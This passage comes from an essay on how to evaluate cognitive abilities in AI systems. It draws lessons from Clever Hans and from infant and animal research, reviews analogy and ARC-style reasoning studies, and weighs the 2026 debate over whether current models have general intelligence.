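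In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025, Mitchell explains how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst solved the puzzle. Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been using small changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

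These controls worked because they used questioners who did not know the answer, whereas earlier questioners always had. Repeating the original test a thousand times would only have produced more correct answers. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could read human faces with a skill nobody had suspected. Anyone who noted only that he failed at sums would have missed that skill.

### What research on babies and animals can teach

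Psychologists who study animals and babies run into both mistakes constantly, because their subjects cannot explain what they are doing. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) recalls Frank's remark that psychologists have spent decades testing another "alien intelligence", human children.

The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they don't yet understand that hidden things still exist. Many later researchers think babies understand this much earlier but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. Similarly, an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not mind the mark. Animal researchers therefore try to make comparisons "species-fair" by giving each species a version of the task that suits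 its senses, body and motives.

They also look for mundane explanations of exciting results. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet show in which a circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies, some only six months old, then reached for the helpful triangle, apparently because they preferred kindness.

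But in 2012 a second team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, so they ran the show again with the bounce in different places. The babies reached for whichever puppet had appeared in the scene with the bounce, and they had no preference when the circle bounced in both scenes. In 2015, the lead researcher of the first study presented evidence that small changes in the second team's show had made the circle's goal unclear. Researchers in 37 laboratories then repeated the original experiment with many more babies, and in 2024 they reported no significant preference for the helper.

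AI researchers rarely go through so many rounds, though there are exceptions. In 2023, one researcher gave GPT-4 forty tests that psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who has only read the label believes is inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all of them. Other researchers then altered the tests systematically, as Frank recommends, and concluded that GPT-4 and other models had relied on shallow shortcuts.

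In her talk, Mitchell offered six principles based on such work. She asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in whatever they test. They should doubt every explanation, including their own, and design control experiments to rule out alternatives. They should also vary the test items and be curious about how a system produces its answers. The fifth principle, on performance and competence, is to consider whether something incidental is hiding an ability. Finally, researchers should study the errors and welcome results that go against their hypothesis. Most of these principles protect against giving a machine too much credit, but the fifth also protects against giving it too little.

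### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If abc changes to abd, most people say that pqrs should change to pqrt. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people or better at several kinds of analogy, including this kind. This was surprising for a model that had only learned to predict text, but that text might have contained similar puzzles.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, wrote less familiar versions of the puzzles, for instance with larger gaps between the letters, and concluded that the claims about GPT-3 might not hold up. They also tested people on the puzzles, but only to confirm that the puzzles were valid, not to set a score for GPT-3 to reach.

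In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &, and showed the altered alphabet with each puzzle. If e and m swap places, for example, the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f. Then if abc changes to abd, bcd changes to bcm, because m now comes after d. Some puzzles had up to three extra complications, such as a longer string.

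People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while GPT-3 and its successors up to GPT-4 did substantially worse on the altered ones. For puzzles with two or three complications and reordered letters, each accuracy figure came from 490 samples. That gives a margin of error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies.

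Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed the models' errors on poor counting instead. To find the letter two places after d in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count along it, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to do the counting, it did roughly as well as people. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting may have been the obstacle. They add that people also have to keep track of the places, but can look back at the printed alphabet.

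The experiment with the program satisfies the test for an incidental obstacle fairly well, because the program could count but GPT-4 still had to work out what to count. It is less convincing for puzzles that need only the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the solver understood the altered alphabet. If a model can say which letter comes after d and still gets the bcd puzzle wrong, counting is unlikely to be the reason.

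These models are several generations old, so the results are no guide to what current ones can do. But the results show that people and machines can need different help with the same task, since a printed alphabet was enough for the people while GPT-4 needed a way to count.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles like those in Chollet's ARC, but simpler. Each is about one basic idea, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models from 2025 on 480 of these puzzles, 30 for each of 16 ideas. The models had to draw the answer and state the rule behind it. The study compared their answers and rules with those an earlier study had collected from people online.

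They then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it used the idea the puzzle was about, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The columns after the first are percentages of the correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear |
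|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If we leave out missing and unclear rules, people gave the intended rule with 91.1 per cent of their correct answers. Mitchell summarises the comparison as about 90 per cent for people and 70 per cent for models. o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people did, but it more often reached them through an unintended rule.

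In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a column. A person stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude listed the rarest colours in numerical order and took the second, which happened to be right.

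The human figure is less certain than it looks, because some of the rules people gave were missing or unclear. If all of those had been unintended rules, people would have given the intended rule only 74 per cent of the time, about the same as the models. That is unlikely, but nobody can recover the missing rules. The conditions also differed, because people saw coloured pictures and so could not be misled by numbers. Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if given the grids as numbers.

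The models may also not have used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid the model had drawn, and it did in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. This is some evidence that the models used those rules, but a rule can fit an answer without having produced it. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, fits the answer 95, although Claude had reached it another way.

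When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their scores understated their ability to find rules, whereas with numbers the scores had overstated it. Gemini solved 5.8 per cent of the picture puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. For o3, the figures were 29.2 and 40.0 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, which lowered their scores.

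### A failure of abstraction or a different one?

A few examples never determine a single rule, so "intended" means the rule that the designers had in mind and that most people find natural. Beger and colleagues avoid calling the unintended rules incorrect. Some fit the examples only by accident, but others may be reasonable ideas that people wouldn't think of first. The two kinds differ in what happens when the puzzle changes.

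Rules about colour numbers are the weakest, because the numbers are arbitrary labels that could be changed without changing the puzzle. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols in the original public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent in another. Part of its success evidently depended on the usual digits. It might have relied on patterns in the numbers, or the symbols might have been harder for it to read, which would be an incidental obstacle.

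Claude had a better rule for a puzzle about which of several overlapping shapes was at the bottom. It picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the space it spanned, which makes sense because other shapes cover parts of the bottom one. The rule works for every grid in that puzzle but would fail if the bottom shape were nearly complete and a shape on top had holes in it.

In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a magenta cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this as a substitute for the real idea. But being connected to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside, close to one a mathematician might choose. The rule's weakness is that it applies only to cells that touch the black area, so it would miss the middle of a thick magenta object.

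A rule's similarity to the human rule is therefore a poor measure of how general it is. Testing the rule on more cases is a better measure. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

Those figures look bad for the model, but they contain some evidence in its favour. It solved 63 per cent of all the grids. If its successes had been scattered at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and something less dependable for many others. One wrong cell makes a whole grid count as wrong, so some failures may have been slips in copying, which people make too.

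Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activity. They compared pairs of puzzles that had something in common with pairs that did not, and measured how often the pair with something in common produced more similar activity. Chance would give 50 per cent. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the figure was 73.4 per cent for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5 per cent for puzzles about the same human idea, such as inside and outside.

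So the model's activity reflected what has to be done to the objects more than the designers' original idea. If the model uses this grouping, it has a sensible abstraction of its own. But Mondorf and colleagues have found only a correlation and have not shown that the grouping helps the model solve anything.

The number of examples matters too. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples supplied with each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. When they gave it 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58 per cent. A shortcut that fits three examples by accident is unlikely to fit another 21. The network could learn a general rule, but it needed more examples than the puzzles provide.

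Someone who understands a rule can use it in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models on five other uses of the rules in 400 public ARC puzzles. The models had to write the rule as a program, tell correct examples from incorrect ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. They scored 63 to 89 per cent on the standard puzzles, but passed all five extra tests for only 21 to 58 per cent of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five for 1 to 8 per cent.

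Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 90 per cent of the time will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting, which can hide an ability. And many people who understand a puzzle cannot write a program, so a person might fail too. The models' contradictions are stronger evidence that they lacked a firm grasp of the rules. They often broke a rule in one test after stating it correctly in another.

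### Unfamiliar mistakes

A child who subtracts 38 from 52 and gets 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Her teacher will recognise the mistake and can predict which other sums she will get wrong. Tests for people rely on such familiar patterns. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, whose work inspired *PotARCin*, argue that a good score is evidence of understanding only if those who misunderstand do so in the ways people do. A machine may misunderstand in a way the test wasn't designed to detect.

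The best-known machine mistakes of a kind people don't usually make involve adversarial images, which are pictures altered to deceive a program. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but an image-recognition program labelled the original a panda with 58 per cent confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

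The trick works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a program multiplies each of 150,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the image "panda" if the total is above zero. People can't see a change of 0.007 in each value. But if every change lowers the total, it falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5, which could easily change the label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

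An attacker usually needs to know a program's weights, or test it many times, to find a pattern that fools it. Nobody can do the same to a human brain, so we don't know how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. It is therefore unfair to compare a program with people using only patterns designed to fool the program.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the features behind these mistakes are useful. They altered photographs so that a program mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled each photograph with the program's wrong answer. The whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. But a new program trained only on these pictures did far better than chance at recognising unaltered photographs. It had learned from patterns that people cannot see but that help to tell cats from dogs.

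Adversarial images matter a great deal for security, since a criminal might use them to deceive a camera, but they are weak evidence that a program has learned nothing general about cats.

An odd mistake in a chatbot's answer proves even less if someone went looking for it. A model that answers 99 per cent of simple questions correctly will make at least one mistake in 200 questions about 87 per cent of the time. If the questioner publishes only that mistake, readers will think the model is far worse than it is.

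A mistake that recurs whenever a question is changed in a certain way is better evidence. The Yale Review essay describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. All the models they tested did substantially worse with such details. Even this result needs a comparison with people, because pupils also learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter.

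Sometimes the shortcut is clear enough for us to predict where it will fail. A 2018 paper described a network that could tell malignant from harmless skin marks with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a mark malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. The network would raise false alarms in a clinic that photographs every mark beside a ruler. A medical student who had learned to look for the ruler would make the same mistakes.

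## Do current AI systems already have general intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They think that strange methods and mistakes are no reason to deny AI models general intelligence. All four are researchers at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. By September, leading figures at Nvidia and OpenAI were also saying that AGI had arrived, though with much less argument.

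### The argument from clear cases

Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They rely on clear cases because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. The claim about humans is an assumption that LeCun and others deny. Chen and colleagues set this objection aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

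Chen and colleagues then drop demands that people don't meet either. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, they don't require a general intelligence to be perfect, since few people know everything even about their own subject. It doesn't have to be able to do everything, either. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't do anything like that, but nobody considers people less intelligent for it. A general intelligence also doesn't have to work the way a human does, and it doesn't have to surpass humans, since that would make it a superintelligence.

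They do require breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those fields, not merely having something to say about them.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached it in 2025, when interrogators judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert level requires achievements such as a gold medal in an international olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two. They don't require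 the third for general intelligence, because hardly any human has reached it.

The last step in Chen and colleagues' argument is to infer that the models are intelligent from what they do. We judge other people, they say, by listening to them and watching them solve problems, not by "peer[ing] inside their heads". We conclude that people are intelligent because that explains what we see better than anything else does. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they think it should accumulate in the same way for a machine. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, usually without having seen them solve an olympiad problem.

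### Bodies, goals and alien minds

Chen and colleagues reply to ten common objections, by the count in Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026). In several replies, they describe someone or something that lacks the supposed requirement but we would still call intelligent. For example, they answer the objection that models have no body by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent because he communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

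Critics also say that models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept this but compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately and speaks only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't required for intelligence. They similarly reply that slowly learned skills still count.

They argue that people who complain that machine intelligence is alien confuse what intelligence requires with what evolution happened to give humans. The abilities to solve hard biology problems and to count the letters in a word may go together only in people. When a model has the first ability but not the second, its intelligence looks fake because a person with the first would also have the second.

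Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks these replies are too quick. Hawking had a body, and he chose his own projects. The radio alien may show that something without a body can be intelligent, but the question was about *general* intelligence. Conner also denies that the objection is anthropocentric. As he understands it, a general intelligence needs to act, receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt, which does not require a human body, and many who make the objection are willing to call some molluscs intelligent.

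This is a better objection than the one Chen and colleagues answered, but it doesn't clearly exclude current models. A coding model runs its code, reads any error messages and tries again. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra received feedback on its moves and formed at least some goals, though someone else decided that it should play. A critic who insists on physical feedback has to explain why feedback from a program isn't enough.

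### Human tasks without the human manner

Chen and colleagues keep a human standard for the tasks and the level of performance, but drop it for how the machine works or learns. This combination is consistent, but they run into trouble when deciding which tasks to include.

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes moving about in the physical world. When critics mention this, Chen and colleagues call the demand for physical abilities anthropocentric, although their own definition is already anthropocentric. Story grants that a disembodied alien might be intelligent, but by their definition it would not have AGI.

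They could reply that the definition covers only cognitive tasks, and they do say that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. But someone then has to decide which tasks count as cognitive. A nurse who sees from across the ward that a patient looks worse than yesterday is using her eyes, her memory and her experience of other patients. It would be odd to say that she isn't thinking, or to exclude her task because a chatbot can't walk through a ward.

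Memory raises the same problem. We can describe learning a job over six months as a task that humans do, and models with fixed weights have not been shown to do it as well as people. We can also describe it as the way humans become good at a job, in which case Chen and colleagues would not require it of a machine. Whether today's models count as generally intelligent may depend on which description we choose.

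One solution is to describe each task by its result. If the task is to give a patient the right treatment in the sixth month, a machine may rely on notes, new weights or anything else, as long as it gives the right treatment. Chen and colleagues can then consistently keep the human list of tasks while excusing a machine from doing them in the human way, but they can't drop a task because it is difficult for machines. They could instead give up the human list and require only success across some wide range of tasks. They would then need another way to choose the range, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a neutral one.

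Other critics object to the level of ability required. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks that Chen and colleagues set the bar low when it suits them. They don't expect a model to match number theorists in number theory and physicists in physics, because no single person does, but they overlook that no one has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. He suggests comparing machines with people who have the same energy and space. He likens the present comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its speed against a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

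The comparison with the cannon supports a different conclusion. A cannonball can't steer, climb or land, so it doesn't fly, and using less gunpowder wouldn't change that. An airliner uses far more energy than a bird and still flies. A limit on energy makes sense in a contest of efficiency, but in a test of general intelligence it is more important to find out what the machine can't do.

### Is behaviour enough?

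The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing in both discussions, accepts inference to the best explanation but says it must take account of everything we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, even though the fruit looks the same. Likewise, knowing that a speaker is human is part of our evidence that she is intelligent, and we lack that evidence for a machine that gives the same answers.

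Maudlin is right about the evidence. When a person explains a theorem well, we can assume many other things about her because we know a lot about people who can do that. We know much less about machines that can. But the shopper who has heard about the imitations can still cut the fruit open, and researchers can similarly examine a model more closely. They can study its internal activity and give it thousands of varied tests, far more than we use to judge a person in everyday life. Even if each answer from a machine is weaker evidence than the same answer from a person, all the answers together can still be useful evidence.

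Another commenter asked Maudlin whether excellent performance alone could ever persuade him. He said no and cited a lookup table like Block's. He thinks intelligence means doing something appropriately similar to what we do, so he applies a human standard to how a system works. The standard is loose, since he would more readily accept a silicon-based alien that had evolved, and the word "appropriately" leaves open how similar a machine must be.

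In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and models is unfair. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. But our concept of intelligence comes from humans, and nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligence. We do know the operating principle of a language model, because engineers built it to predict the next token. Vannacci thinks this principle explains the model's behaviour, so we have no reason to add intelligence to the explanation. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible, but he thinks anyone who claims a model has it would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

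This is partly right. Once a conjuror shows us where he hid the card, we stop wondering whether he can read minds, but "it predicts the next token" explains much less than the hidden card does. GPT-3 also predicted the next token and could do very little of what GPT-6 Astra does, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference between them. To explain that difference, we would need to know what each model learned, and the engineers can't tell us in any detail. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

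Even a complete explanation of how a machine works might not support Vannacci's argument. We know exactly how a calculator adds, and it still adds. If neuroscientists fully explained human thought, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans need no evidence of intelligence because the concept comes from them. But then a machine fails his test because people understand how it works, which is an odd reason for it to lack intelligence.

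In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues beg the question. He distinguishes the problem of what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from the problem of how we could find out whether it does. The distinction matters because Chen and colleagues work from clear cases and decline to give a strict definition.

People recognised clear cases of water for thousands of years before chemists discovered what it was made of. A colourless liquid with a different composition is not water, even if it quenches thirst just as well. If intelligence is like water, humans have some inner nature that makes them intelligent, and a machine could behave as we do without having it. If intelligence is more like physical fitness, to which Chollet compares it, it consists only of enough success at enough different tasks. Chen and colleagues need either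 the second view or a reason to think that models share our inner nature. The models' behaviour does not show which view is correct.

### Does the success extend to anything new?

Some critics say that models only interpolate, filling gaps between the examples in their training data, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion agrees but adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another points out that the distinction is hard to apply to a large network, and cites a paper that LeCun co-wrote.

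The difficulty comes from the number of measurements that describe each example. Suppose we have 100 examples and measure one thing about each, such as height. The chance that a new example from the same source falls between the lowest and the highest is 99/101, or 98 per cent. If we take 1,000 unrelated measurements, the chance that it falls within the old range on all of them is (99/101)<sup>1000</sup>, about two in a billion. By this standard, nearly every new example lies outside the old ones, and a network that handles it correctly has extrapolated. The measurements inside a real model are related to one another, so the figures would differ, but the claim that a model "only interpolates" is not a simple observation about what it does.

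A more specific worry is that the training text leaves out relevant information. Another contributor says legal scholars have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges publish their reasons, but their written decisions omit some of what decides a case, so a model trained on those decisions has no way to learn it. This claim is about results, so it can be tested by comparing a model's verdicts with those of real courts.

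In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the broadest case against Chen and colleagues. They say that success on even many benchmarks is poor evidence of general intelligence, because developers train for the tests and models then do worse when conditions change slightly. They cite a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

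Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when told that the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from very different processes.

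Knowing when to withhold judgement is part of judging sources well, so a test that scored confidence as well as ratings would have recorded the models' failure in this study. We can therefore object to the failure without requiring models to use a human process. Developers may also reduce this fault, and we can't infer from the result how models from late 2026 would do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they are defending the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter for it. But under Legg and Hutter's definition, working in an unfamiliar way counts against a machine only if it makes the machine fail at some task.

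They also cite economists, one of whom estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. AI's effect on productivity depends on how quickly companies adopt it, what it costs and which jobs it suits. A country could have many brilliant mathematicians and a stagnant economy. The studies they cite on how many work tasks AI can do date from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

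### The September 2026 claims

On 6 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so both companies benefit if people believe the claim, which still has to be judged on the evidence.

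AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, and found none that they generally accept. Astra's results vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. We can't compare percentages from different tests directly, but Astra evidently has very little left to gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 and a lot on AutomationBench.

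OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society notes that other mathematicians still have to examine the proof, and that a result produced by several systems together is not evidence of what one of them can do.

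One proposed test, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to make something that its designers can't explain from its design. Another, the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make coffee, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

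The table compares Astra with these tests and with definitions from earlier sections.

| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Meets it, if weaker models already did, as they claim |
| Imitation game (Turing) | Passing for a human in typed conversation | Not tested; earlier GPT models have passed |
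| Lovelace Test | Making something its designers can't explain | Not tested; AGI Society cites earlier GPT models |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Met on one set of games; not tested on most skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities at the level of a well-educated adult | No published score; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Above the human median on ten faculties | Not tested |
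| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten set tasks | Not shown |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Every job that humans are paid to do | Fails, since many jobs need a body |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | Fails on its own; not tested with a robot |
| Legg and Hutter | High reward across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score |

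Most of the entries record missing evidence rather than failure, but tests that nobody has run don't support Huang and Brockman either. Astra clearly fails only where a test needs a body, and a critic who accepts Chen and colleagues' reply about Hawking will ignore those rows.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026), AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Another researcher quoted in the article says that no definition is stable enough for anyone to judge OpenAI's claim. That is too pessimistic, because each definition in the table can be judged on its own terms, even if people never agree on one. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes a similar view in discussing Chen and colleagues' article. It describes human-level intelligence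 as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

In the first sense, general intelligence means doing well across a wide range of intellectual work compared with one person. Astra does mathematics, programming, science and conversation at or above the level of most adults, and it has learned unfamiliar games from little experience. Anyone who denies that Astra has general intelligence in this sense needs a reason that wouldn't also rule out most people. In the second sense, the definition Chen and colleagues started with, general intelligence means matching people at almost all cognitive tasks. The evidence doesn't show that current systems can do this. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a job over several months as a good employee does, and nobody has published a comparison of Astra with people across the whole range of human abilities.

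### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who say that Astra isn't AGI are often accused of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the usual complaint. People treated chess as a mark of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it became less important in discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the news barely covered it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, we dismiss it as mechanical so that we can still see ourselves as distinct. A friend of the writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

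He is probably right about 1995, but those people could have been mistaken. Everyone they had met who could discuss science fluently could also remember yesterday's conversation, and they would have assumed the machine could too.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation. In their view, AGI used to mean flexible competence in new situations, and some people have weakened it to mean scoring high on benchmarks or doing a large share of economically useful work. They blame this partly on commercial incentives.

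Both sides can find support in the history. In 1970, according to Scientific American, Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". At least two of those need a body. Chen and colleagues say that critics require a body only of AI. That may be a bad requirement, but AI researchers set it for themselves decades before chatbots. However, Minsky's machine didn't have to be the best at anything, so a critic who now asks for revolutionary discoveries is asking for more than he did.

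Revising a test is a correction if the old test didn't measure what people thought it did. Deep Blue, for example, showed that a machine could play chess better than anyone and do nothing else. Dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was therefore right, and would have been right even if the champion had been a narrowly trained human.

Critics have no good reason to revise a test of general intelligence if the only thing wrong with it is that a machine passed. They can justify a new test by naming the ability the machine lacks, giving evidence that it lacks it, and saying in advance what result would change their minds. They should also give the new test to people. If most adults fail, it may be a good test of something else, but it doesn't test the general intelligence we credit to most adults.

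Replacing a test does not always mean changing the goal. ARC Prize has introduced harder puzzles and then games as machines caught up, but Chollet has defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills since 2019. Developers had trained their models on large numbers of puzzles like his, which gave him a reason to replace the puzzles regardless of who was winning. But now that Astra has used fewer moves than people did, claiming that efficient learning never mattered would be changing the goal.

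Forrester accuses Marcus of retreating from an earlier definition of AGI. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write that definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. Marcus had published the tasks before Astra existed, so he did not invent them to exclude it. Forrester's complaint that the tasks set a higher standard is fairer. A system could match a well-educated adult at everything and still fail at tasks that only a few exceptional people can do, and Marcus would then have to say which standard he means by AGI.

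Standards also change when people come to value different things. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, says that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. We now care more about solving new problems. This change began with books, so it wasn't made to exclude machines. Still, it makes a model's enormous recall less impressive to us than it would have been to a scholar in 1700.

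People also have financial reasons to prefer one definition to another. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Scientific American asks how such a panel would decide. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which work is economically valuable, which people to compare the system with, or what share of the work counts as "most". If the panel settles those questions after seeing the model's results, the company that loses will accuse the panel of changing the standard.

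## What is at stake in keeping or dropping the human standard?

Anyone who plans to act when AGI arrives needs to know what to look for, as does the panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement. A government waiting for a machine that resembles a person could overlook one that is dangerous in a single respect. But if it drops the comparison with people altogether, it will struggle to judge whether a machine can do a nurse's job, or to refute a company that claims it can.

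### Machines that may never become human-like

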